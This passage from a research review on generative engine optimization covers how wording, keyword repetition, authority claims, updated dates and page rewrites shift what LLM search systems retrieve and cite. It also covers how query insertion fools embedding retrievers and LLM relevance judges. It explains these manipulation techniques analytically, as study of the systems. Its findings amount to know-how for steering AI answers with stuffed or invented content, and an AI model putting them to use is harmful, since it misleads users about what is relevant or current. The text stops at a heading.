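These results seem to conflict. In ConflictingQA, models largely ignored style, but in later work a single sentence could change the answer. Lining up the findings by kind of wording removes part of the conflict:

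| Kind of wording | Wan and colleagues, web passages | Du and colleagues, false statements | Shopping experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported praise | Not tested | Not tested | No better than a neutral sentence |
| Confident tone | No gain, or a loss | No reliable gain from "definitely"; a loss from "might" | Not tested |
| Formal or technical tone | No gain, or a loss | More persuasive | Not tested |
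| Emotional tone | Not tested | More persuasive | Small gain from warnings about skin damage |
| Appeal to authority | No gain, or a loss, from scientific references | More persuasive | Large gains in two experiments, mixed results in another |

Researchers count different things as style. Confidence did little in either experiment that tested it, and vague praise did little in the shopping tests. The largest gains in the shopping tests mostly came from sentences that would be evidence if they were true, such as a customer count, an expert recommendation or a clinical trial. A model that responds to "chosen by over 10,000 customers" is responding to a factual claim, even if it hasn't checked it. The exception is "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", which had a large effect on GPT-4o without adding any information.

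The tasks differ as well. In ConflictingQA, each passage ran to about 365 words and had its own facts and arguments, so tone was only one of many things that could sway the model. The shopping tests mostly used matched products, so the added sentence was the main difference between them. In EoBench, the model had no competing text and could weigh the false statement only against its memory.

This may also explain why authority failed in one experiment and worked in others. In the experiment where it failed, the editing model added scientific references to passages that already argued for an answer, and the references did not have to bear on the question. "According to the World Factbook", by contrast, attaches the authority directly to the disputed fact. Audio experts had almost no effect when cited for a coffee machine, which also suggests that an authority must be relevant to have any effect.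 If so, the older finding about relevance is compatible with the newer ones about authority.

Models clearly differ a lot in how they respond to social proof. In the skincare test, the same social proof led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose the unknown brand 7% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 81% of the time. But none of these experiments repeated the ConflictingQA edits on newer models, so the age of the models could still account for part of the conflict. The results for formal language also remain unexplained. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that making a whole passage more technical makes its answer harder to find, whereas a single formal sentence still states it plainly.

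A direct test of claimed authority would give current models two versions of each ConflictingQA passage. One would add a sentence that states the passage's answer, and the other would add the same sentence beginning with "according to" and the name of a relevant body. Wan and colleagues found that a sentence that makes the answer obvious raises the win rate by itself, so only the second version's gain over the first would come from the authority.

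## Keyword repetition and what search retrieves

A search system has to find a page before a language model can respond to its wording, and the oldest way to get found is to use the words people search for. Sometimes this helps readers as well. Suppose somebody asks "How long does a cordless vacuum battery last?" and a product page answers in one short sentence, which its owner could edit in two ways:

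| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Original | "Expect 40 to 60 minutes on a full charge." |
| Matching | "A cordless vacuum battery lasts 40 to 60 minutes on a full charge." |
| Stuffing | "Expect 40 to 60 minutes on a full charge. Cordless vacuum battery, long cordless vacuum battery life, how long cordless vacuum battery last." |

The matching version makes clear what lasts 40 to 60 minutes. The stuffed version adds 14 words but no new information. How much either edit helps depends on how the search system scores pages.

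### Keyword scores

BM25, the keyword formula in the test system that Kim and colleagues built, gives a page a weight for each word of the query. On a page of average length, the weight is

tf(k + 1) / (tf + k)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears on the page, and k sets how quickly further repetitions lose their value. At k = 1.2, a common setting, the weights are:

| Occurrences of the word | Weight |
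|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.96 |
| No limit | approaches 2.20 |

BM25 multiplies each weight by a measure of how rare the word is, then adds up the results for all the query words. If a page already uses one query word three times and lacks another that is equally rare, using the first word seven more times adds 0.39 to its weight, while using the missing word once adds 1.00. So even with a pure keyword formula, a page gains more from covering the question than from repeating part of it.

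Long pages contain more words of every kind, so BM25 also has a penalty for length. It replaces the k in the denominator with

k(1 − b + b × page length / average length)

where b is usually 0.75. On a page twice the average length, three occurrences score 1.29 instead of 1.57. Stuffing therefore has a small cost. If it makes an average page a tenth longer, a query word that appears once drops from 1.00 to 0.96.

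### Embeddings

Many newer systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that summarizes what it is about; BGE-M3, a freely available model, produces 1,024 of them. The system does this for the query (q) and for every document (d), and compares the two lists by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A page about "run time per charge" can score well for a question about battery life even if the page and the question share no words.

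This calculation doesn't count words, so the gain from repetition has no fixed ceiling, unlike in BM25. Repeating a word changes the summary of the whole text, by an amount that depends on what else the text contains. A crude model treats a passage as the average of its word vectors. If the passage has 40 words unrelated to the query, adding a five-word query once gives a cosine similarity of 0.12, and adding it three times gives 0.35. The score nearly triples, while in BM25 three occurrences are worth only 1.57 times as much as one. Real embedding models take each word's context into account, so they don't follow this model exactly.

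Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested keyword repetition on five models. They took random passages from a collection of more than 8 million, put an unrelated query at the start of each, and checked how often the passage then ranked in the top five of the whole collection for that query.

| Embedding model | Query added once | Query added three times | Only its keywords, three times |
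|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% | 42.9% | 19.4% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% | 34.0% | 15.1% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 18.4% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Arctic | 4.3% | 42.5% | 24.7% |

For four of the five models, adding one copy of the query to a random passage had almost no effect, but three copies ranked it above nearly every real passage in a large share of trials. Strings of random words did even better than random passages: with three copies of the query, BGE-base put 74.6% of them in its top five. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query dominates a text more easily when the text has no coherent subject. Adding the query also worked well on the four rerankers they tested, which rescored 100 passages from a keyword search. MonoT5-base, for example, put the irrelevant passage in its top five 26.6% of the time with one copy and 61.2% with three.

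These embedding models date from 2022 to 2024. The passages were also short, averaging around 58 words, so three copies of a query made up a good part of the text. They would make up a much smaller part of a full web page, unless the system splits pages into passages first.

### Exact matches against answers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested subtler differences between documents. For each test, they wrote 250 questions from facts in Wikipedia articles, made two versions of each document, and compared the scores embedding models gave the two versions. In the test of literal matching, one question was when Seyhun was born. Both versions gave the date, but one spelled the name "Seyhun" and the other "Seyhoun". The models gave the version with the exact spelling a higher score. In the test of repetition, they gave higher scores to documents that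 mentioned the question's subject more often.

The published example of repetition doesn't quite isolate the effect of repetition. The question is where James Paul Maher was born, and the preferred version adds a sentence with his full name and dates. In the lines shown, the other version has only "Maher", so a careful reader would also find the preferred version a safer match.

One question in a final test was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document was mostly the game's title, repeated three times, with a remark about mixed reviews. The other named Ubisoft as the publisher, but in the middle of text about a town in Nigeria. Even the best search models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. That document was also longer and gave its answer further down, which both count against a document, so repetition can't explain the whole result. When the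 researchers gave such misleading documents to language models, the models answered 34% worse than with no documents.

A newer paper, *From Association to Causation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem in a company's document store. A search of 471 documents for how to assess the security of sending data across borders ranked the national guideline on that subject sixth. A document about data processing in cars ranked higher because it used "data", "cross-border", "security" and "assessment" more often. The researchers then built a small collection to reproduce keyword stuffing. With BGE-M3, the document with the answer had an average rank of 2.88, and a trained reranker improved this only to 2.63. Their scoring method, which discounts words that a document shares with the query, reached 1.25. However, they designed the collection to show the problem their method solves,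 and the method did worse than plain embedding search on three public benchmarks. Shared words are usually a sign that a document is relevant, so discounting them loses useful information.

### Language models as relevance judges

Language models can rerank search results, and they can also replace human assessors when researchers evaluate search engines. Most of the evidence on keyword stuffing comes from the second use. Passages are usually scored from 0, if they have nothing to do with the query, to 3, if they are dedicated to it and contain the exact answer. Adding the query's words to an irrelevant passage doesn't add an answer, so any rise in the score is a persuasion effect.

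*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes nine models made when judging whether passages were relevant to a query. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. To test whether the words caused the mistakes, the researchers inserted queries into 100-word strings of random words. With minimal instructions, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these nonsense passages the top score. It was fooled less often when the query's words were scattered through the text instead of inserted whole, and when it was given more detailed instructions.

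They also tried real passages that both GPT-4 and human assessors had judged irrelevant. The query raised more scores here, but mostly only to 1. These passages came from a search for the same query, so many were probably close to its subject, and a few matching words could be enough to raise their scores.

The nonsense passages had little effect on GPT-4o, and Tamber and Lin confirmed this. When a random passage began with the query, GPT-4o never gave it a score of 2 or 3, whether the query appeared once, twice or three times. Llama 3.1 8B did so in at most 2.1% of cases. Repetition had almost no effect on these two judges, although it lifted irrelevant passages to the top of an embedding search.

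Later experiments on other models were less reassuring. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the words of a query from its meaning. They put one of three sentences at the start of a passage that human assessors and the model had both judged irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

- an answer without the query's words: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions"
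- the query's words without an answer, in a sentence about "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping
- the query itself

They tested four small open models. Gemma 3 4B gave most of the irrelevant passages the top score once they contained the full query, and it scored the word-grouping sentence about as highly as the real answer. Qwen3 8B mostly gave the word-grouping sentence a 0, and adding the full query to irrelevant passages had fairly little effect on its scores or Mistral 7B's. The answer without the query's words usually earned only a 1 or a 2. Those low scores are partly reasonable, since few people would call a goldfish an "orange cyprinid", but they suggest that a page with a good answer can score poorly if it avoids the asker's words.

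Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, repeated the test on two larger models and counted how often each rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had. Inserting the English query raised this rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3 32B. Elsewhere the paper gives baselines of 19% and 23%, which would make both rises larger. Keyword stuffing can't account for most of these errors, because the models made many of them without it.

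Resistance to keyword stuffing varies by model, and newer models aren't always more resistant. GPT-4o, released in 2024, resisted it better than some open models from 2025. The two newest experiments used only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the models in current search products would respond.

### Ninety days of citations

Experiments with inserted queries show that repetition can work on some components of a search system, but they don't show which pages get cited in practice. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 June and 21 September 2026. Most came from 651 questions about home internet, asked every day, and the rest from 55 questions about business software from small vendors.

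Comparing pages across the whole web would be misleading, because a page on a popular website gets more citations for reasons unrelated to its text. The researchers therefore compared each page only with others on the same website:

log₂(1 + citations) = website baseline + β × page properties + error

The baseline accounts for everything a website's pages share, such as the site's fame. The main comparison covers 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites. It examines 14 page properties, including length, headings and how closely the page matches the questions. To measure best-paragraph match, the researchers used an embedding model to compare each paragraph with every question and kept the highest similarity.

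A page whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations (95% confidence interval 11.1% to 20.1%). A better-matching title went with 14.1% more. Only these two properties passed all five of the researchers' statistical checks, including a correction for testing many properties at once. The number of words, headings, lists and tables made no clear difference. The best-matching paragraph was typically 45% of the way down the page, so it didn't need to be near the top.

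Title match had no effect for ChatGPT alone (−0.2%), but best-paragraph match did have one (+9.5%). The researchers attribute the title result to ChatGPT searching with its own queries. In the replay through OpenAI's API, it wrote about four short queries per search, kept 43% of the question's words, and added the current year to 23% of its queries. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries. A page owner who repeats one exact phrase may therefore be targeting a query that ChatGPT never sends.

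The result for best-paragraph match fits the experiments on ConflictingQA, in which relevance to the question helped a passage more than style did. Martinez also names topical relevance and position in the context as the factors with the most reproducible effects in the literature. The effect of best-paragraph match was weaker on the internet providers' own pages, at 5.2%, and passed only two of the five checks there. Chen and Koudas attribute this to shared templates, which make the pages similar.

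### FAQ blocks and other popular advice

People who sell GEO services often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box or structured data, which is code that labels the parts of a page for machines. Chen and Koudas estimated the effect of each in two ways:

| Addition to the page | Difference in citations across all websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
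| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |

The differences are all statistically significant across websites, but none are within websites. FAQ blocks appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter, so in a comparison across websites, the effect of a website's popularity looks like an effect of FAQ blocks.

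A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose every page of a popular website gets 100 citations and every page of an obscure one gets 10, with or without an FAQ block. Each website has 100 pages, and 43 pages on the popular website and 23 on the obscure one have a block. Pages with a block then average 69 citations and pages without one average 48, although the block has no effect on either website. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

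An FAQ block may still help if it contains a paragraph that answers a real question well, but that paragraph would help just as much under any other heading.

### How much retrieval explains

Matching the questions helps a page get cited, but page properties leave most of the differences in citations unexplained. For ChatGPT, all the page properties together explain 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. Citation counts on odd and even days agree closely, so chance is not the main reason for the unexplained variation.

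Chen and Koudas sent each question through the API 13 times and counted how often each page appeared in ChatGPT's search results and how often it made the top five. These two counts explain 32% of the same variation, with a confidence interval of 24% to 42%. When they shuffled the counts among pages of the same website, the figure fell to 0.05%.

Part of the gap between 32% and 2.8% is expected, because ChatGPT can cite only pages it retrieves. Retrieval counts are therefore more directly tied to citation counts than a page's wording is. Wording also affects retrieval, so the two figures don't measure separate causes. They do show that pages from the same website start to differ at retrieval, before the model writes its answer.

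We still know little about what determines a page's rank in ChatGPT's search results. Rank had a correlation of 0.20 with a page's closest embedding similarity to the queries and 0.08 with its best BM25 score, so similarity in meaning predicted rank better than shared words did, but neither predicted it well. Google's rankings are a poor guide too, since 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. Retrieval also changes over time. The replay was run after the 90 days of collection, and it explained 42% of the variation in the last days but only 14% in the first two weeks.

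### Brand names in the search and the answer

Some of the words in ChatGPT's queries come from the model's memory. Chen and Koudas asked the model to recommend brands for each question without using web search. ChatGPT named the brands it had recommended in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. Pages about a well-known brand can therefore match queries that name it even when the user didn't mention it.

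Brand names also affect the answer once the pages are in the context. In the experiment with fixed product facts, revealing the names moved some companies up the rankings and others down. Spectrum, a cable company, appeared in the top three of ChatGPT's model 33 percentage points less often when its name was visible. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. The questions about home internet came from a project for a fiber provider, and the researchers conclude that the model ranks a cable company lower for fiber questions even when the facts are identical. Revealing who had published the outside excerpts had less effect. The resulting change was 1.3 times the change from repeating a prompt for ChatGPT's model and 1.6 times for Gemini's.

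Third-party pages matter more for small vendors than for large companies. When a cited third-party page named a software vendor, the odds that ChatGPT's answer would also name it were 39.7 times as high. For large internet providers, the odds were only 4.2 times as high, because the model already had information about them.

The other main findings also held in the software market. Title match was associated with 26.4% more citations and best-paragraph match with 12.9% more. FAQ blocks again seemed to help only in comparisons across websites (+22.5%, compared with −1.9% within websites). Retrieval explained 30% of the variation and page properties 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 629 pages.

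### Matching is not stuffing

The study tested GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar, which are small models that companies sell through their APIs. Consumer apps may search and cite differently. All the questions were commercial, in English and about the American market, and the researchers wrote them for organizations that use their monitoring service. They could not analyse about a third of the cited pages. The results for page properties are associations, so a page with a well-matched paragraph might also be better in some way that nobody measured. The experiments with brand names do show cause and effect, but they used product profiles written for the experiments.

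The study also can't show whether keyword stuffing works. A clear answer would score high on best-paragraph match, but a paragraph of repeated queries could too. A third measure, the word overlap between a page and the questions, was associated with 9.1% more citations but narrowly failed one of the five checks. It counts each distinct word once, so a page that uses "battery" ten times scores the same as one that uses it once.

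## Experiments that rewrite pages to win citations

A rewriting experiment can test keyword stuffing more directly than link counts from live systems can, because the researcher edits one page, leaves its rivals unchanged and compares the answers. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment of this kind and introduced the term "generative engine optimization".

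### Nine rewrites of one page

The researchers collected 10,000 queries, including real Bing and Google searches, Oxford essay questions and posts from a Reddit forum, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. The published scores come from a test set of 1,000 of these queries. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each query with its five pages and had it write five answers, with instructions to cite a source after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in each of nine ways, and compared the answers before and after each rewrite.

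Their main score is the position-adjusted word count, which is a page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight for early sentences. For page c in answer r,

score(c, r) = Σ (sentences citing c) |s| × e^(−pos(s)/|S|) ÷ Σ (all sentences) |s|

Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and |S| is the number of sentences. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 100% for each answer. In an answer with four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, the pages would get 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%.

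For a second score, "subjective impression", GPT-3.5 rated each citation on seven aspects, such as its relevance and how likely a user was to click it. The researchers rescaled these ratings to have the same average and spread as the first score.

| Rewrite | Position-adjusted word count | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Unusual words | 20.5 | 20.4 |
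| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Cited sources | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Better fluency | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

The unedited page gets close to 20% because five pages share each answer. Keyword stuffing lowered the page's share on the main score but raised its second score a little. The loss may not be real, since the stuffed and unedited pages both score 19.8 in another table in the paper's appendix. Stuffing produced no worthwhile gain in either table.

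Adding evidence to a page worked well, but not clearly better than changing its tone. Improving a page's fluency, which should leave its facts unchanged, helped as much as citing sources. The fluency gain is a persuasion effect, unlike the gain from adding statistics.

The added statistics did not have to be true. In one published example, for a query about whether robots should replace human workers, the rewrite adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" without a source. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez lists the lack of a strong truth check among the experiment's main limitations. Some later rewriting prompts, such as those in *AgenticGEO* (2026), forbid made-up sources and quotations, though the model may still produce them.

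### What "40% more visibility" means

People who sell GEO services often promise "up to 40% more visibility". As Martinez explains, the figure comes mainly from the quotations row above, where the rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is 7.9 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. These numbers measure a page's share of the answer's text, weighted by position, when GPT-3.5 had already been given the page. The experiment didn't test whether a search would find the page, and it recorded no visits or purchases.

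Others have also misquoted the numbers. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026), a paper about British gambling brands, attributes the 40% gain to citing sources, but the original table shows a 27% gain for that method. The paper also reports a 3% gain for keyword stuffing, where the original shows an 8% loss on the main score.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested a commercial product, Perplexity. Adding quotations raised the main score from 24.1 to 29.1, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9. But stuffing raised the second score from 24.7 to 28.1, so whether it helps again depends on the measure. The test had only 200 examples, and the researchers uploaded the pages as files instead of letting Perplexity search for them.

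### The same edits on newer models

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tried most of these edits on more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three domains were product searches (shop goods, video games and books) and three were question answering (web questions, news and debates). They measured how many places a page moved up in GPT-4o mini's citation order after the edit. They also tested two edits of their own, one that combined the older edits and one that put a short summary at the top of the page.

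Only three of 54 combinations of edit and domain showed a statistically significant gain. (The count of 54 assumes nine edits, but the published table has ten.) All three gains came from the two new edits and were in product search, not question answering. No edit led Claude 3.5 Haiku to cite a page earlier in any domain. The edits did not include keyword stuffing.

The best average gain was 0.36 of a place, for summaries on shop goods. Some products moved further than that in either direction, with 26.2% moving up, 12.8% moving down and the rest staying where they were. Moving an unedited page to the top of the model's context raised it much further, by 2.77 places for shop goods and by 0.70 to 1.89 places in the other domains.

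Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the first experiment to the choice of score, because a model can write more words about a page without citing it earlier. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, went back to the original queries and a similar word-and-position score, and the gains still disappeared. They put an advertiser's page next to five Google results and applied the nine rewrites to it:

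| Model writing the answer | Share of the unedited page | Share after the nine rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 10.9% to 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 4.6% to 5.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 5.2% | 2.8% to 3.7% |

Every rewrite did worse than no rewrite on all three models. Newer models may respond differently from GPT-3.5. The pages were also different, because GPT-4o mini had written the advertiser's page, and rewriting probably can't make a language model's text much more fluent.

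### Two pages with one difference

These rewrites change many things at once, so they can't show which change mattered. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested 18 factors separately by giving models two pages that differed in only one of them. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a company that sells marketing and customer-service software. They started from 100 product reviews, replaced the brand names with invented ones, and had GPT-4o write each pair of pages at nearly equal length. They showed the pairs to six models as web search results, in both orders unless order was the factor being tested, and recorded which page the model cited first across 252,000 trials.

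They report the results as odds. Odds of 4 mean that the model cites one version first four times for every time it cites the other first, which is 80% of the time. Odds above 10,000 simply mean that one version nearly always won. These are nine of the 18 factors:

| Expected winner | Rival | Odds with GPT-5.2 | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the right products | Covers other products | Over 10,000 | 221 to over 10,000 |
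| Listed first | Listed second | Over 10,000 | 1,795 to over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 | Dated 2019 | Over 10,000 | 14 to over 10,000 |
| Has the query's key terms | Lacks them | 40 | 6 to 40 |
| Gives the price | Gives no price | 30 | 6 to over 10,000 |
| Confident | Heavily hedged | 4.8 | 2.7 to 754 |
| Supports its claims with evidence | Gives no evidence | 2.1 | 2.1 to over 10,000 |
| Neutral tone | Promotional tone | 2.1 | 1.3 to 362 |
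| Organized in sections | Dense paragraphs | 1.25 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Relevance and position had the most consistent large effects. Evidence helped significantly in at least four of the six models, and formatting made no consistent difference. The neutral version did better than the hyped one in all six models, although the difference was statistically significant in only two or three.

The keyword result concerns matching the query's terms, not repeating them. The confidence result shows that heavy hedging hurts a page, but not that a plain sentence gains anything from added confidence. The published example of hedging is a vacuum cleaner that "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction", which is more hedged than what most people would write. The harm from hedging fits the finding by Du and colleagues that "might be" makes a claim less persuasive.

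Position also looks stronger here than it would in most searches, because when two pages differ only in their order, the model has no other basis for choosing between them. Order had a much smaller effect on ChatGPT's model in Chen and Koudas's test with eight sources.

The preference for a recent date is easy to exploit. The two versions had the same facts and prices, so changing 2019 to 2026 was enough to win. Vishwakarma and colleagues list updated timestamps among the quick wins for site owners. If nothing else on the page has changed, a new date can mislead the model about how current the information is.

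### Putting retrieval back

These are all fixed-context experiments, so the model always receives the edited page. Kim and colleagues tested edited pages that might not reach the model. Their system searches 171,003 web pages, reranks the results and passes the top ten to GPT-5 mini. For each of 2,700 queries, they picked a page that had reached the top ten, had GPT-5 mini rewrite it without seeing the query, put the rewritten page back in the collection and ran the search again.

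Before the edits, 58% of these pages appeared in the top 20 of the initial search, before reranking, and the model cited 50% of them. Rewriting only the body text reduced these figures to 53% and 47% on average, which are relative losses of 9% and 6%. None of the ten rewriting methods raised the citation rate. Eight of them came from the original experiment, so the results can be compared edit by edit:

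| Rewrite | Aggarwal and colleagues: change in share of the answer | Puerto and colleagues: places gained, shop goods | Puerto and colleagues: places gained, web questions | Kim and colleagues: change in citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | +10% | +0.11 | −0.04 | −3% |
| Better fluency | +28% | +0.06 | +0.03 | −1% |
| Simpler language | +14% | +0.03 | +0.02 | −4% |
| Technical terms | +18% | +0.05 | +0.01 | −6% |
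| Unusual words | +6% | +0.09 | −0.07 | −8% |
| Cited sources | +27% | −0.01 | +0.03 | −4% |
| Added statistics | +31% | −0.07 | −0.53 | −4% |
| Added quotations | +41% | +0.06 | 0.00 | −7% |

Adding quotations was the best edit in the first experiment and among the worst in the last. Adding statistics moved pages down by half a place on web questions. Neither changing the tone nor adding evidence helped consistently across the three experiments.

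A rewrite can lower a page's search ranking in several ways. It can replace the words that people search for. One rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" to "somnolence". It can make the page much longer, so the matching words make up less of the text. It can also push the answer further down the page, which lowered pages in the reranking even when the answer was intact. Small losses matter because the model receives only the top ten pages. In 5.8% of cases, the page slipped from tenth place to eleventh.

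The worst results came from AutoGEO, a method from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). It has a language model work out rules for what an AI search engine prefers, then rewrites pages to follow them. These rewrites tended to be long, and only 58% of the pages stayed in the top ten. The model cited 39% of all the rewritten pages, which works out at 67% of those that were still in the top ten. A test that looked only at pages in front of the model would therefore show citations rising from 50% to 67%, while the site owners would see them fall from 50% to 39%. (The 67% is partly a survivor effect, because the pages that stayed in were probably the most relevant ones to begin with.)

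Pages full of keywords can do well in the initial search but poorly in later stages. Kim and colleagues compared pages rewritten by three models and counted how often each model's version ranked highest. Llama 3.3 70B wrote short, keyword-dense versions that often mentioned the query's terms without answering the question. Its versions ranked highest 42.2% of the time in the initial search, more often than either other model's, but only 13.0% of the time in the reranking and 7.0% in the final answer.

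Editing a page's title, description, headings and structured data worked better than editing the body. These edits put 22% more pages in the top 20 and raised citations by 2%. The size of this benefit depends on the test system, which gives the title as much weight as a whole passage. The researchers' own method, designed to suit each step, did best, with a citation rate of 58%. It adds key names and numbers to the title and headings, and moves the main claim to the start of the text.

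The average losses are rough because every page started in the top ten, so the edits could push pages out but not bring any in. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite to show how many pages would drop out after any change. But the losses do not depend on a single component. They shrank to 2% in the initial search when the researchers replaced keyword matching with embeddings, and citations fell further, from 77% to 68%, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers.

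### Rewriters that learn

The original nine rewrites follow fixed instructions, while newer methods, including AutoGEO, use feedback from a search system to decide what to change. Liu and Xu describe a page by 13 properties, such as its length, the number of statistics and how authoritative it sounds. Their method has a model write a page for each of eight combinations of settings, keeps the combinations that do best on visibility and quality, and repeats this for eight rounds. They report that the resulting pages beat the unedited page on all three models. Because these are new pages with their own content, the gain can't be credited to wording.

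Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, first ask why a page has no citation. They had a language model compare 949 pairs of retrieved pages in which one page had a citation and the other didn't. It attributed the failures to these causes:

- missing, outdated or otherwise unsuitable information for the query (65.5%)
- technical faults, such as text that the system couldn't load (23.6%)
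- causes outside the page, such as a better-known rival with the same facts (5.5%)
- poor presentation of information that was there (5.4%)

Three people checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 84%. If the labels are roughly right, changing only a page's style addresses about one failure in twenty.

The AgentGEO method diagnoses what is wrong with a page, makes a targeted repair, checks whether the page is cited and tries again if it is not. The reported citation rates rose by 15% to 40%, in relative terms, on queries not used during editing. AgentGEO changed about 5% of each page, compared with 25% for methods that apply general rules, which reduced citations for some specialized topics. Many of AgentGEO's repairs add missing information, so this result, too, is mostly about content.

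The groups that design these methods also test them, and each allows different edits. A method that can write a whole new page has an advantage over one that can add only a sentence. In *Humanity's Last Choice* (October 2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that benchmarks don't separate this advantage from a method's skill, including E-GEO, which compares rewriting methods on product rankings. They propose a test protocol and a classification that records which part of the page each edit changes, what it does there, and which cue it targets, such as authority, evidence or persuasion. The classification labels what an edit is meant to do, but the proposal doesn't settle which manipulative edits work.

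### When competitors rewrite too

Most of these experiments edit one page while its rivals stand still. On the web, rivals can copy any trick that works. Suppose five equally good pages share an answer, and a rewrite makes a page 1.5 times as attractive to the model. If k pages adopt it, each of them gets

1.5 / (5 + 0.5k)

of the answer, and each page that doesn't adopt it gets 1 / (5 + 0.5k). The figure of 1.5 is invented, but it gives a single adopter almost the same share that quotations earned in the first experiment.

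| Pages that adopt the rewrite | Share of each adopter | Share of each other page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | – |

The first page to adopt the rewrite gains 7.3 points, all from its rivals. Once all five pages have adopted it, each is back at 20%. No owner can then safely drop the rewrite, because a page that did so alone would fall to 14.3%. In Puerto and colleagues' product searches, the average gain per adopter also fell towards zero as more of the ten pages used the same edit.

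Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page added cited sources, the visibility of Google's top result fell by 30.3% and that of the fifth result rose by 115.1%. They see this as a chance for small websites to catch up with large ones. The change looks lopsided because the two percentages are measured from different starting shares. A top page that fell from 28.7% of the answer to 20% would lose 30.3% of its share, and a fifth page that rose from 9.3% to 20% would gain 115%. The same model rewrote every page to the same instructions, so the pages may have become more alike, which would pull all their shares towards 20%.

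Shares have to add up to 100%, so if all five sites add the same kind of evidence, none of them gains any share. The quality of the answer can still change, because real test results give the model better material, while invented figures make the answer worse.

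## Named sources against repeated claims

Websites can copy each other's claims, so a search may return the same one several times. Suppose two pages give a vacuum cleaner's battery life as 60 minutes and another gives it as 40. A model could judge each page by how reliable that kind of source usually is. It could count how many sources reached each figure independently, for example by running their own tests. Or it could choose the figure that appears most often, even if one page copied it from the other.

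Independent agreement is evidence, but a copy adds none. To see why, take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset. Suppose that a forum user is right 60% of the time and an official registry 90% (both figures are invented). One user's word gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of that user's answer. If a second user checks separately and agrees, the odds multiply:

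1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

A second independent user making the same claim raises its probability from 60% to 69%. A copy of the first user's post leaves it at 60%, because the copy would read the same whether the post was right or wrong. The registry's statement gives odds of 9 to 1. Six independent users could outweigh it, since their combined odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, but no number of copies of one user's post could.

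Many real pages fall between independent evidence and mere repetition. Two newspapers that rewrite the same agency report aren't independent, but an editor who checks the report before printing it adds a little evidence.

### Invented sources for invented facts

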